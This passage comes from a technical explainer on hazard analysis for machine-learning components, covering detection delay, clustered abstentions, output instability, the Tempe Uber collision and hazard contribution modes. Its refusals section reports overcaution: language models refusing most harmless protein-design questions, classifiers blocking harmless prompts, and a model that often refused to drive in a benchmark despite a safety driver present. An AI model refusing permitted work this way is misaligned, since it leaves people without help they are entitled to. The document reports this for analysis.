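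Some robots can stop and wait for each output. *Same Path, Less Time* (2026) compares methods that hold a robot still during each computation, which takes 150 or 206 ms for the models it studies, with methods that let the robot keep moving. Waiting removes most of the staleness but adds to the total time, and a car travelling at 50 km/h cannot stop for each computation.

### Accuracy against delay

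A larger network or a sharper image usually makes an output more accurate but later. Ordinary benchmarks compare each output with the image it came from, so they don't penalize delay. *Towards Streaming Perception* (Li, Wang and Ramanan, 2020) introduced streaming accuracy, a score that includes the effect of delay. For every frame of a 30-frame-per-second video, it compares the detector's latest finished output with the objects in the current frame. The table uses average precision (AP), a standard score for detectors that runs from 0 to 100.

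| Detector | Time per image | Streaming AP |
|---|---|---|
| Large and accurate | 700 ms | 6.2 |
| Small and fast | 31 ms | 6.0 |
| Medium | 57 ms | 12.0 |
| Medium, sharper image, with forecasting and better scheduling | 93 ms | 17.8 |

The large detector scored 38.0 on the ordinary test, so the delay reduced its score by more than four fifths. The small detector kept up with the video but was too inaccurate to benefit. Forecasting moves each box to where the object should be by the time the detector's output is ready. This reduces the effect of delay, so a slower and more accurate detector became the best choice.

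The better schedule sometimes left the computer idle. Suppose a detector takes one and a half frame intervals and has just finished, halfway between two frames. If it starts at once on the latest frame, which is already half an interval old, its output will be two intervals old when it arrives. If it waits for the next frame, its output will be only one and a half intervals old.

These results date from 2020, and the best balance depends on the hardware. *StreamYOLO* (2022) points out that once a detector finishes within one frame interval, the benchmark always compares its output with the next frame, so extra speed doesn't improve the score, which then depends on accuracy.

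The combined score also hides poor detection of small objects, which matters for braking because distant pedestrians count as small objects. None of the first three detectors in the table scored above 1.0 on them, whereas the large one scored 17.0 in the ordinary test. A team that chose the medium detector because its combined score was twice as high would gain almost nothing in detecting distant pedestrians, the people it most needs to detect early.

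Weng and Yun's network can switch between two image sizes while driving. The smaller image is quicker to process and hardly affected lane-keeping, but it led to many more red-light violations, because traffic lights are small. Using the full-size image only near traffic lights cut the violations from 42 to 15 in one comparison and from 43 to 17 in another. The simulator gave the system the positions of the lights. A real car would need a map to locate them, and the map would not help it anticipate hazards such as a child behind a van.

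How much a delay matters also depends on how the car drives. *Software-Hardware Co-optimization for Modular E2E AV Paradigm* (2026) found that a combined driving score rose by 20.33 per cent when the system went from 1 to 20 frames a second. Of the two networks it compared, UniAD occasionally took far longer than usual and dropped frames. VAD had steadier timing but drove faster and more aggressively, which made it more sensitive to delay.

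### Abstentions come together

At a threshold of 0.7, the invented classifier withholds 15 per cent of its labels. Suppose it withholds 10 per cent in clear weather and 60 per cent in fog, and a tenth of the driving is in fog. The average is still 15 per cent, but a fallback designed for that average would face four times that load in fog.

Long gaps also become far more common. If each label independently had a 15 per cent chance of being withheld, five in a row would be withheld about 8 times in 100,000. With the fog, this happens nearly 8 times in 1,000, about 100 times as often. Five withheld labels cover half a second and 7 metres of road.

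Bad conditions cause this clustering because they lower the scores of many labels at once. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) set a limit of 20 per cent on the share of objects that a detector could miss. With a single threshold for all weather, the detector exceeded this limit in fog. Setting a separate threshold for each kind of weather brought the share back within the limit, but produced between 1.6 and 117 false alarms per image. The fixed threshold therefore overloads whatever handles missing labels, while adjusting it for the weather can overload whatever handles false labels.

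*SIFT* (2026) measured how abstentions cluster in a detector that checks the written reasoning of language models. The detector abstained on 51 per cent of cases, and disproportionately on long pieces of reasoning, on languages and models that differed from those it was built for, and on cases where the model's final answer was wrong. The 49 per cent it judged were therefore easier than average, and its accuracy on them overstates how well it would do on the rest.

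A team can look for clustering by calculating coverage separately for each group of inputs. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) defines the coverage of a group g as

P(confidence ≥ threshold | g)

In the example, coverage is 90 per cent in clear weather and 40 per cent in fog. Coverage can also differ between classes. Most of the methods compared in *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) abstained more often on the rarer class. If "pedestrian" is rarer than "other" on the roads, the invented classifier may abstain more often on pedestrians, and "pedestrian" is the only label that makes the car brake.

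When the fallback is a person, the cases form a queue. Suppose an operator takes 30 seconds to answer each request from a driverless car, and so can answer 120 an hour. If each car in a fleet of 300 sends a request every four hours, the fleet sends 75 an hour, which one operator can manage. If a power cut causes each car to send one every ten minutes, the fleet sends 1,800 an hour and needs 15 operators.

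Something similar happened in San Francisco in December 2025, when a power failure put traffic lights out across the city. According to Waymo's *autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its robotaxis treat dark signals as four-way stops but occasionally ask for confirmation. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals in one day, but a spike in requests created a backlog that delayed some replies and added to the congestion. Bloomberg's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025) describes taxis that froze and caused traffic jams. Smart Cities Dive (2025) reports that Waymo directed the fleet to pull over and park. Waymo also planned an update to make the cars more decisive at such junctions. The cars would then ask for confirmation less often, which would shorten the queue but would be an improvement only if their unconfirmed decisions are good.

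According to a comment from Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law, some robotaxis were also blocking others. Remote assistance that treats each car as independent may have trouble clearing such a jam, because one car may have to move before another can.

Changing the rule for passing cases to people helps with the queue but can weaken human checking as a safeguard. *Learning to Defer in Congested Systems* (2024) studies the moderation of online posts, where every post sent to a human delays later ones, so a fixed threshold works badly when arrivals and staffing vary. *Queue & AI* (2026) uses a mathematical model of people checking AI drafts. Congestion makes the checkers' time more valuable, so the best policy in the model is to check only drafts with a higher apparent risk. In workflows where risk and congestion rise together, people then check less when errors are more common. This may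 be an efficient use of staff, but it is a poor basis for claiming that a human will catch the difficult cases.

The mix of cases can also affect reviewers' accuracy. In a user study in *Too Much of the Same* (2026), participants were less accurate on the class that made up most of their cases. Exploratory analysis suggested that long runs of identical answers led them to switch wrongly to the other answer. If nearly all the labels withheld in fog were "pedestrian", a reviewer might start to doubt correct "pedestrian" labels.

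### Refusals, unfinished answers and time-outs

A language model that refuses a request has abstained, but often because of a policy rather than doubt. Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026), in *RefusalBench*, gave 19 models the same 141 questions about protein design and found strict refusal rates from 0.1 to 94.6 per cent. A third of the questions concern ordinary human proteins, and the others involve increasingly dangerous targets. The model that refused 94.6 per cent must therefore have refused at least five in six of the harmless questions. Weidener and colleagues note that a refusal at any step of a pipeline ends the whole job.

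A refusal may not come from the model. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes the model's written refusal from a block by the provider's classifier, which can stop a request before or during the answer, and from a filter applied afterwards. On a set of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, the provider's classifier blocked 17.4 per cent of requests to Claude Opus 5, and the model refused a further 6.2 per cent. A worksheet should list these as separate causes, because changing the model's instructions may do nothing about the classifier. Software can easily detect a block if the provider returns an error code. A written refusal is ordinary text, so a program may pass it on as if it were the answer.

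Models can also refuse physical tasks. During the development of DrivingBench, GPT-6 Astra often refused to drive the car, even though a human driver sat with a foot over the brake.

An unfinished answer is harder to notice than a refusal. If a model reaches its length limit after listing 8 of a patient's 11 medicines, the list can look complete. Providers usually return the reason the text stopped, and the consumer should check it before using the answer. Asking the model to state the number of items first gives a second check. An answer can also be incomplete because the model hedges. Weidener and colleagues found that 9 of 18 models hedged but partly helped on the most dangerous targets, and a simple count of refusals misses such answers.

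After a time-out, the consumer knows that no answer has arrived, but not whether the work was done. If an agent orders a spare part and gets no reply for 30 seconds, the supplier may or may not have received the order. If the agent sends the order again, it could buy the part twice, unless the order has a unique number that lets the supplier ignore duplicates. A reply that arrives after the agent has stopped waiting is a late output, and the agent needs a rule for handling it.

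A time limit that is too short also causes gaps in the output. In one test of an early version of DrivingBench, repeated delays of 400 ms left the car's controller without a valid plan for 2.7 per cent of its steps, because a single such delay was enough for the plan to expire. With language models, time-outs mostly affect the questions that need the longest reasoning. A model that writes 50 tokens (word fragments) a second under a 60-second limit can't finish an answer that needs more than 3,000. Leaving those questions out of a test makes the model look better than it is, as leaving out refusals does.

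## Unstable output across similar inputs

A model's output is unstable when it differs across inputs that should get the same output. A label that arrives on time with a high score can still contribute to a hazard if the next label contradicts it. Instability comes in three kinds.

Instability across time is a change in output between successive moments of one scene. The invented classifier might label a person crossing the road "pedestrian", then "other", then "pedestrian" again, a case that Molloy and McDermid cover with "intermittent". Instability across small changes is a change in output caused by a slight alteration to one input, such as a different value for one pixel. Instability across runs is a difference in output when a model receives exactly the same input twice. An ordinary classifier rarely does this because it repeats the same arithmetic, but language models often do because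 they usually pick each word fragment at random from a probability distribution.

Instability is easier to find than a wrong label because a team can compare the model's outputs with each other. The team can look for contradictions in unlabelled road footage, although the comparison won't show which of two contradictory outputs was wrong.

### How far an input can move

Engineers express stability under small changes as a condition on one input x, usually called local robustness:

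f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ with distance(x, x′) ≤ ε

Here f is the classifier, x′ is an altered version of x, and ε is the largest alteration for which the team wants the label to stay the same. The distance can be the largest change to any pixel, or something easier to picture, such as an angle of rotation. ISO/IEC (2023), a standard on neural networks, gives the example of a photograph of a car that the network should still label "car" after any rotation of up to 5 degrees. For a numeric output, exact equality is too strict, so the condition becomes |f(x′) − f(x)| ≤ δ, where δ is the largest tolerable difference.

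In the invented classifier, the label depends on the lead, which is the amount by which one class's raw number exceeds the other's. Suppose that, near a given image, changing every pixel by up to ε can move the lead by at most K × ε. The label then cannot change while ε is below lead / K. Take an image with a lead of 2.6, which gives a score of 0.93, and let K be 100, with pixel values running from 0 to 1. Its label cannot change while ε is below 0.026, or about 7 of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image. A second image has a lead of only 0.5 and a score of 0.62, but K is 10 there, so its label is stable up to a larger ε, 0.05, despite the lower score.

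The braking logic's input is less stable than this, because it receives only accepted labels. A score of 0.7 corresponds to a lead of about 0.85, so the system withholds the first image's label once the lead has fallen by 1.75. That could happen at ε = 0.0175, a third smaller than the ε at which the label could flip. A team that wants to know how steady the car's behaviour is should therefore count "withheld" as one of the outputs of f.

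Mathematical methods can sometimes prove that the condition holds, but they can also produce a counterexample or end without an answer. ISO/IEC notes that they may not scale to large networks. A proof for 1,000 test images does not guarantee that the condition holds for the next image. Global properties, which hold for all possible inputs, are easier to state when every input has a meaning, as in a system that keeps aircraft apart. They are harder to state for images, because it is hard to specify the range of pixel values that a street scene may contain.

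The condition does not depend on the correct label. A classifier that labels everything "other" satisfies it for every image and every ε, and a car that relied on it would never brake. If the label for x is wrong, a proof of local robustness shows that every nearby image gets the same wrong label. If ε is too large, the condition rules out correct changes of label. For example, if the distance counts altered pixels, a child's head appearing beside a parked van is a small change, but the label for that spot should change.

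### Two sequences, both 60 per cent correct

For a sequence of T labels, the flip rate is the share of steps at which the label changes:

flip rate = (number of frames t, from 2 to T, with f(x_t) ≠ f(x_{t−1})) / (T − 1)

It measures instability only while the correct label stays the same, so the team has to follow one object at a time. The table shows two invented sequences of ten labels for one pedestrian, with P for "pedestrian" and O for "other". Suppose the engineers have changed the braking logic to require three P labels in a row before braking, to reduce needless stops.

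| Labels | Correct | Flip rate | Braking starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPOPOOPPPO | 6 of 10 | 5/9 = 0.56 | frame 9 |
| PPPPPPOOOO | 6 of 10 | 1/9 = 0.11 | frame 3 |

The gap is six frames, or 0.6 seconds, in which the car covers 8.3 metres. If the pedestrian is 15 metres ahead at frame 1 and the car brakes at 8 metres per second squared, the car stops just in time with the second sequence but hits the person at about 41 km/h with the first, even though both sequences have an accuracy of 60 per cent.

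A low flip rate does not guarantee early braking either. The sequence OOOOPPPPPP also flips once and is 60 per cent correct, but braking starts only at frame 7. The good result for PPPPPPOOOO depends on the car continuing to brake once it has started. If the braking logic released the brakes at the first "other", the car would brake for only 0.4 seconds and then continue at about 38 km/h.

The engineers could instead trigger braking when three of the last five labels are P. The two sequences would then trigger it at frames 4 and 3, and the gap would shrink to 0.1 seconds. However, if a lamp post is falsely labelled P in 10 per cent of frames, independently each time, the chance at any given frame that the last three labels are all P is 0.1 per cent, while the chance that at least three of the last five are P is about 0.9 per cent. Errors on a real lamp post are not independent, so both figures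 are probably too low.

### The collision in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car travelling at about 70 km/h struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed what the software had recorded. Radar detected her first, and the software's later labels for her came from lidar, which measures distance with laser light.

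| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | none |
| 5.2 | other (unknown object) | stationary |
| 4.2 | vehicle | stationary |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the lane to the left of the car |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | switches several times between vehicle and other | switches between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | bicycle | stationary |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the left lane |
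| 1.5 | other | stationary, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's lane, fully in its path |

The software never labelled Herzberg a pedestrian. Molloy and McDermid say it did so 1.2 seconds before impact, but the record shows the label "bicycle" at that moment, which is when the software recognised the danger of a collision.

The prediction software used these labels to give each object a goal typical of its class, such as following the lane for a vehicle. It normally combined that goal with the object's previous positions to predict where the object would go. Whenever the label changed, it discarded the previous positions and treated the object as new. It gave objects labelled "other" no goal and assumed they would stay still. So although the sensors had been detecting Herzberg for more than four seconds, the software had no continuous record of her moving towards the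 car's lane. At 1.5 seconds before impact it planned to steer around a stationary object, and 0.3 seconds later that plan no longer worked.

The software did not brake when it detected the danger. Uber had programmed it to hold back braking for one second whenever avoiding a collision needed more than 7 metres per second squared of braking, or a very rapid increase in braking, because false alarms might otherwise have caused violent manoeuvres. The software did not alert the human operator when this pause began. When the pause ended, 0.2 seconds before impact, the software sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown, because Uber had also decided against braking hard when that could only make a collision less severe, not prevent it.

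The recorded speeds put the car about 22 metres from Herzberg when its software detected the danger. Stopping in that distance would have required a deceleration of about 8.4 metres per second squared, which is more than the limit of 7 but less than the roughly 9 that the police measured for this car on that road. If the car had begun braking at 7 at once, it would still have hit her, but at roughly 28 km/h instead of 63. Uber also limited how quickly braking could build up, to 5 metres per second cubed, so the brakes would have needed 1.4 seconds to reach 7.

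### Which part was the classifier's

The classifier contributed the wrong labels and the changes between them, and the software that used its output contributed the rest of the sequence. The path predictor dropped the previous positions, treated unknown objects as stationary and had no goal for a pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk. Another part of the software delayed the response.

The software could predict Herzberg's crossing only if its label for her was both correct and steady. The label stayed "bicycle" from 2.6 to 1.5 seconds before impact, and the software kept some tracking history during that time. It still predicted that she would travel along the left lane, because it assumed that bicycles follow lanes. NTSB reports that the software could use a person's observed movement to predict a crossing away from a crosswalk, as long as the label stayed "pedestrian".

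The two official accounts differ slightly about why the label was never correct. NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a technical annex, attributes the missing "pedestrian" label to the location, because the design made no allowance for people crossing away from a crosswalk. The final report says that the software could identify pedestrians there, and treats the wrong label and the missing goal as separate limitations. If the annex is right, a design rule caused part of what looks like the classifier's error.

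After the collision, Uber changed the path predictor so that it keeps an object's previous positions when the label changes. It also added crossing away from a crosswalk as a possible goal and removed the one-second pause. Uber ran the sensor recordings through the new software and reported that it labelled Herzberg correctly 4.5 seconds before the original moment of impact and started braking more than 4 seconds before it. This is weak evidence about any single change, because Uber ran the simulation itself and the new version contained other changes. The new version also got the label right, so the test doesn't show whether keeping the positions would have been enough with the old labels.

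The NTSB emphasised the consumers of the output and how Uber managed the risk. It expected a system in development to misclassify objects and criticised Uber for having too few safeguards when that happened. Uber had switched off the car's factory-fitted emergency braking to avoid radar interference, and it relied on one operator, who was watching a television programme on her phone. An attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to start responding in time.

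The useful safeguard to list in a worksheet is to keep label-independent information when an object's label changes. A person's measured position is the same whether the software labels her a vehicle or a bicycle, so a path predictor that kept it would have been less affected when the classifier changed its label.

### Stability and robustness in standards

In 2023, ISO/IEC defined stability as the extent to which a network's output stays the same when its inputs change, and sensitivity as the extent to which the output varies. In a note, it wrote that a more sensitive network is less likely to change its outputs when the changes are informative, which contradicts the definition of sensitivity and looks like a mistake.

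The next part of the series, which ISO/IEC (2025) circulated for comment as a draft in December 2025, defines stability more specifically, as the ability to produce "invariant output under specified perturbations on input". A claim that a classifier is stable thus has to specify the perturbation, such as rain or a rotated camera. The draft defines robustness more broadly, as maintaining performance "under any circumstances", including conditions that the system's designers did not intend it for.

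A robustness test can compare accuracy with and without a disturbance, passing the system if the drop is below a preset threshold. If light fog turns 50 of the invented classifier's correct labels wrong and 50 of its wrong labels right, accuracy stays at 826 out of 1,000, although 100 labels have changed. A stability test compares the labels each input receives with and without the fog, so it would find all 100 changes. According to the draft, such comparisons need no labelled data, and a system passes if the share of failed comparisons does not exceed a set maximum.

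ISO/IEC also allows for robustness that comes from an organisation's procedures. A system can qualify as robust by accurately detecting a disturbance and handing control to an operator, even if the model is unstable. In Tempe this arrangement was nominally in place, but the software alerted the operator 0.2 seconds before the impact.

The draft also suggests describing a model as robust if its predictions vary little across repeated runs with dropout, or if its scores indicate low uncertainty, which is harder to accept. In Anthony and Kamnitsas's skin images, dropout was no better than chance at detecting rulers, which were absent from the network's training data. A network's predictions can vary little because it makes the same mistake every time.

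The draft also treats moving to different hardware as a possible source of instability, because the new hardware may use a different numerical precision. It recommends checking whether the network still meets its thresholds after the move. For the invented car, that means testing the classifier on the car's computer as well as on the one used to train it.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) treats robustness testing as one part of AI assurance, along with tasks such as defining requirements and controlling data quality. In a 2026 paper for an international meeting of aviation authorities, EASA asks for evidence that a system works safely and reliably "within its declared operational domain". This is narrower than "any circumstances", and an instability outside the declared domain might not be held against anyone. The collision in Tempe would not have been excluded on those grounds,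 because Uber's own limits allowed testing at night on that street and its cars had driven the route about 50,000 times.

EASA has proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the European Union's AI Act, and AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reported that a second proposal would follow in 2026. In a separate draft of its technical guidance, EASA extends the scope to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error.

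### Repeating a question

An experiment by Kalai, Nachum and colleagues can be used to work out whether disagreement between runs predicts error. They had models answer twice and abstain if the answers disagreed. The share of wrong answers is the plain accuracy minus the score that deducts one point for each wrong answer, and comparing the results with and without the method shows which answers it removed. The percentages below are approximate because the published scores have only two decimal places.

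| Model | Wrong, among all answers | Wrong, when the two answers disagreed | Wrong, when they agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 28% | 66% | 13% |
| GPT-5 | 47% | 81% | 25% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 71% | 29% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45% | 77% | 37% |

Disagreement between answers is a useful warning sign for all four models. For GPT-5, the method removed about 30 wrong answers and 7 correct ones per 100 questions. But agreement is much weaker evidence that an answer is right. More than a third of the answers that Claude Opus 4.5 gave consistently were wrong, and a user who asked twice would have become more confident in them for no good reason.

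The check works best on questions with many possible answers. Two random guesses at a birthday rarely match, so a model that is guessing will nearly always contradict itself. Random guesses match a quarter of the time on a question with four options and half the time on a yes-or-no question. If the model has learned a false fact, its answers may match every time.

Average accuracy on a test can hide this kind of instability. Suppose a model answers 200 questions twice and gets 140 right each time. It might have got the same 140 right, or it might have got 30 of them wrong the second time and 30 others right. Accuracy is 70 per cent in both cases, but the difference matters to a user who asks one question.

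### Rewording a question

Rewording tests whether the answer depends on the meaning of the question or on its phrasing. ISO/IEC describes checks for text that include swapping neighbouring letters to imitate typing errors and adding a random web address to the end of a social-media post. Neither should change the output. A related check adds a positive phrase to a text whose mood a model is rating. The score for "positive" should rise, or at least not fall by more than a set amount.

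Some changes of wording should alter the answer, so a team cannot count every difference as a fault. Claude Opus 4.5, for instance, got more answers right once the question stated the scoring, because the added words indicated when a guess was worthwhile. Paraphrases can also differ in meaning without anybody noticing. "How much paracetamol can an adult take?" asks for a maximum, while "How much paracetamol should an adult take?" could mean the usual dose, so two different numbers might both be correct.

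Paraphrasing a question can reveal errors that repeating it misses. If a misleading phrase in the question causes the mistake, every repeat contains that phrase, so the answers may agree and still be wrong. Rewording the question might remove the cause, but somebody has to check that the new question means the same as the old one.

Instability across runs also makes a passed test weaker evidence that a hazard is absent. Suppose a chatbot recommends a dangerous dose in 5 per cent of its runs on one question. A single run will miss the problem 95 per cent of the time, and ten runs will all miss it about 60 per cent of the time. A team needs 59 independent runs of that question to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing the dangerous answer at least once.

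## Hazard contribution modes: how an output leads to a hazard

Guidewords identify ways an output can be wrong or late, but they don't explain how that output puts the whole system into a hazardous state. In Tempe, this depended on the path predictor and the braking delay as well as on the labels. *Hazard Contribution Modes of Machine Learning Components* (Smith, Denney and Pai, 2020) proposes a classification of the ways a learned component's output can lead to a hazardous system state, and calls each category a hazard contribution mode. It sorts hazardous outputs by whether the developers expected them and whether they were accurate. This gives four modes, and in two of them the output is accurate.

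### Failure modes and contribution modes

Like FMEA, the scheme works upwards from the component to the system, and Smith and colleagues recommend using the two together. Unlike a failure mode, a contribution mode always contributes to a hazard, and it can involve a component that has not failed.

Suppose the invented car has a second learned component, which estimates the car's distance to the lane markings. If the estimate is off by 0.35 metres while the car crosses an empty car park, the component has failed but nobody is in danger. If the estimate is off by 0.09 metres in a tight lane beside a concrete barrier, the component may be working as specified and the car may still scrape the barrier. An FMEA would include the error in the car park, but it could easily omit the one beside the barrier, because no part has failed.

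Three years earlier, *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017) had found a similar gap in a safety standard for cars. The standard defines a hazard as a potential source of harm "caused by malfunctioning behaviour". The analysis recommended broadening the definition to include harm from interactions between people and the vehicle when nothing malfunctions. One such hazard is a driver who becomes complacent because the assistance system seems smarter than it is.

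### Three limits on one estimate

In this scheme, error means the difference between an output and a reference value. The reference is ground truth if there is any, and otherwise the best value according to the training objective, such as a reward. Accuracy here describes a single output, unlike a classifier's accuracy over a test set.

Three limits then apply to the size of the error. An output is accurate if its error is within the accuracy bound. If the error exceeds that bound but still meets the requirement, the output is "not accurate" but acceptable. If the error exceeds the requirement, the output has failed. An error beyond the third limit, the safety threshold, can put the system into a hazardous state. This threshold depends on the needs of the whole system, so it can be stricter or looser than either of the other limits.

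For the lane estimate, suppose the accuracy bound is 0.10 metres and the requirement is 0.30 metres. The car is 2.0 metres wide and the lane 3.6 metres, so a centred car has 0.80 metres on each side. The team reserves 0.30 metres for imprecise steering and another 0.30 for gusts of wind, which leaves a safety threshold of 0.20 metres for error in the estimate. Roadworks then narrow the lane by 7 per cent, to 3.36 metres. The car now has 0.68 metres on each side, and with the same allowances the threshold falls by 60 per cent, to 0.08 metres.

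| Error | Accuracy and requirement | Ordinary lane, threshold 0.20 m | Narrowed lane, threshold 0.08 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 m | accurate | safe | safe |
| 0.09 m | accurate | safe | hazardous, accurate |
| 0.15 m | not accurate, but acceptable | safe | hazardous, with error |
| 0.25 m | not accurate, but acceptable | hazardous, with error | hazardous, with error |
| 0.35 m | failed | hazardous, with error | hazardous, with error |

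A team that tests the component on its own sees only the first two columns, which are the same for both lanes.

The 0.25-metre error meets its requirement but is still hazardous in an ordinary lane, so the requirement is too loose. The 0.35-metre error means the component is not good enough. These problems need different remedies, but Smith and colleagues merge "not accurate" and "failed" into a single category, "with error". A team using the modes should record separately whether the output met its requirement.

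The table also ignores the direction of the error. The diagram in the 2020 paper shows five example errors, including one that is accurate but unsafe and one that is not accurate but safe. A single threshold on the size of the error can't produce both, because if an accurate output is unsafe, every larger error is unsafe too. So the threshold must be closer to the true value on one side than on the other. This is plausible for a lane with a barrier on the left and an empty hard shoulder on the right, where a car can safely be further to the right than to the left.

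The three limits are harder to apply to a label. If the only labels are "pedestrian" and "other", a label can't be slightly wrong, so the middle category is empty. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that classification may need more complicated boundaries and leave the method of finding them to others.

They also assume that somebody can define a safety threshold for the whole system and allocate a share of it to the component. Khlaaf's example of a system-level rule is that an automated car must not cross a lane boundary if this would make another road user, travelling at a legal speed, accelerate, slow down or corner at more than 2 metres per second squared. Converting that rule into a limit on estimation error in centimetres takes a good deal of modelling.

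*Identifying the Hazard Boundary of ML-enabled Autonomous Systems Using Cooperative Co-Evolutionary Search* (2023) describes one way to find such a line. The method searches for combinations of operating conditions and component behaviour that could lead to a hazard. It doesn't use any particular trained model, because a boundary found for one model becomes invalid as soon as engineers retrain that model. For the lane estimate, the search would vary lane width, speed and the size of the error.

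### The four modes

An output is expected if the system's requirements cover the input and the component performs at least as well as it did during validation. An output is unexpected if nobody anticipated it and it did not appear during validation.

An output can be expected and accurate and still contribute to a hazard. Smith and colleagues describe a lane-keeping function whose training data did not account for temporary or removed lane markings. At some roadworks, the component finds a removed line and estimates its distance correctly, and the car drifts into the neighbouring lane. If the new lane lies 0.60 metres to the left of the old one, an estimate within 0.02 metres of the true distance to the old line still puts the car about 0.60 metres off centre.

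In the "expected with error" mode, the same function operates on an ordinary road, but errors from the sensors, their placement and the image processing add up. The component estimates that the lane line is farther away than it is, so a steering correction meant to keep the car in its lane moves it out of the lane. An attacker who tampers with the input can cause the same result.

An output can contribute to a hazard when it is accurate but unexpected. For example, a drone has learned by trial and error to avoid collisions, and banking left earned it the maximum reward in some situations. Another aircraft suddenly appears head-on at short range. The rules of the air require both aircraft to bank right. If the other aircraft's human pilot does so and the drone banks left, both move to the same side and may collide.

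An example of the "unexpected with error" mode is a pedestrian detector that performs well on average in validation. At night it misses a person in dark clothing against a dark background, so the car does not brake.

### Causes and remedies

The expected and accurate mode usually arises when the hazard analysis identified a condition, such as a sensor malfunction or unusual surroundings, but the developers did not reflect it in the training data or objective. Errors in the expected mode can come from unbalanced samples, an objective that ignores the safety threshold, or validation that covers too few of the relevant conditions. Smith and colleagues expect the unexpected modes to share many of these causes, and suggest dataset shift and insufficient validation as further ones.

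They distinguish three kinds of shift. The inputs can change, as when the car drives more at night. The outputs can change, as when pedestrians make up a larger share of the objects near a school. The relation between inputs and outputs can also change, as when a painted line looks the same but no longer marks the lane. Their lane-keeping example seems to be of the third kind, although they present it as expected output and associate shift mainly with unexpected output.

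The preventive remedies are to include known dangerous conditions in the data, to penalise them during training and to test for them. For example, a common training objective penalises the square of the error e. A team could add a term for the safety threshold s:

penalty = e² + 10 × max(0, e − s)

The loss for an error of 0.09 metres is then 0.0081 in the ordinary lane and 0.1081 in the narrowed one, about 13 times as much. Without the extra term, the loss is the same in both lanes, so training does not penalise errors more heavily where space is short. The team also has to record the lane width for every training image, because the threshold depends on it. Smith and colleagues caution that adding diverse data can prevent training from converging.

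For unexpected output, they rely more on runtime measures, such as monitors that detect outputs beyond the safety bounds, mechanisms that disconnect the component, and a second, sufficiently different implementation whose disagreement raises an alarm. These measures work well for large errors. To catch the 0.09-metre error, however, the second source would have to be accurate to a few centimetres, and a satellite position combined with a map might be off by 0.30 metres. It would be easier to check the situation instead, for instance by checking the lane width and slowing down if it is under 3.5 metres.

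*GURU* (2026) describes an older pattern, the Simplex architecture, in which a decision module hands control to a simpler, verified fallback whenever the system approaches the edge of its safe envelope. This limits the harm from an accurate but hazardous output, because the module checks the system's state rather than the output's correctness. But if the module uses the same lane estimate to measure the gap to the barrier, its measurement will contain the same error. *GURU* also notes that identical copies of software share its systematic faults, so running the same network twice does not protect against them.

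### The argument for one mode

Smith and colleagues also use a safety case to show a reviewer that the remedies are enough. A safety case is a structured argument that links safety claims to evidence. They draw it as a diagram of the claims, the strategies for supporting them, and the assumptions behind them. A pattern is a reusable diagram with blanks for the component and hazard.

In the published pattern for the expected and accurate mode, the top claim is that a named component's contribution to a named hazard through this mode is acceptably managed. Two lines of argument support this claim. In the first, the team must show for each of the component's outputs either that the output is not hazardous when accurate or that the system masks it once it exceeds the safety threshold. In the second, the team must show that it has dealt with each known cause of the mode.

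In the narrowed lane, the team can't show that every accurate lane estimate is harmless, because the accuracy bound of 0.10 metres is above the threshold of 0.08 metres. It must therefore claim that the system masks the dangerous estimates. The pattern assumes that the system can detect when an output exceeds the threshold. That assumption is the hardest part to establish here, and the team would need evidence for it.

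The paper also describes, but doesn't print, a pattern that combines the four modes. Under this pattern, a team that has managed each mode has managed the component's overall contribution to the hazard. This holds only if the modes and their causes cover everything that matters, and Smith and colleagues say that their list of modes is not meant to be complete and does not cover all causes. They add that a component's contribution often depends on its interactions with other components, which they leave out of scope. The pattern is therefore useful for organising evidence but does not justify the conclusion that the overall contribution has been managed.

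### Accurate compared with what?

The accurate modes are the most original part of the scheme and also the easiest to dispute. A critic could say that an estimate of the distance to a removed line is wrong because the car needed the distance to the new one. The drone's left turn would also be wrong if its reward had included the rules of the air. If outputs were always judged against what the consumer needs, every hazardous output would be an error by definition, and the accurate modes would disappear.

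The mode of some cases depends only on where the team sets its accuracy bound. With a bound of 0.08 metres instead of 0.10, the 0.09-metre error in the narrowed lane becomes "not accurate" and moves to another mode. No accuracy bound would catch the removed line, because the car would be 0.60 metres off centre even if the estimate were perfect.

In practice, teams measure accuracy against the reference they have, usually labelled test data, and the accurate modes cover hazards that those measurements can't reveal. For example, if the labelling rules reserved "pedestrian" for people on foot, the invented classifier's label of "other, 0.95" for the cyclist is correct by those rules. Testing on more images labelled the same way would only confirm that the classifier works. A hazard analysis therefore needs a row for what happens when the output is correct, as well as a comparison with ground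 truth.

### Expected by whom?

An output's accuracy depends on how it compares with a reference, whereas whether it is expected depends on what the developers anticipated and what they saw in validation. If two companies installed the same lane estimator and it followed the same removed lane line in both cars, the output would be expected at the company whose hazard analysis lists removed markings and unexpected at the other.

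In *Hazard Contribution Modes of Machine Learning Components (Research Summary)*, written for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, Gupta (2020) described unexpected output as output that nobody expects under normal conditions. He noted that "normal" needs a more precise definition before people can use the taxonomy correctly.

The changing labels in the Tempe collision could count as expected, because the NTSB thought such errors normal in a system under development, or as unexpected, because the design did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

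This limits how analysts can use the unexpected modes in a worksheet. An output is no longer unexpected once an analyst has written it down. For example, anyone who has read the 2020 paper already knows about the pedestrian in dark clothing. A team can use the unexpected modes to classify incidents after they happen, or as a reminder to provide general defences such as runtime monitors, but it effectively has only two modes for listing specific outputs in advance.

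### Deviations that the modes leave out

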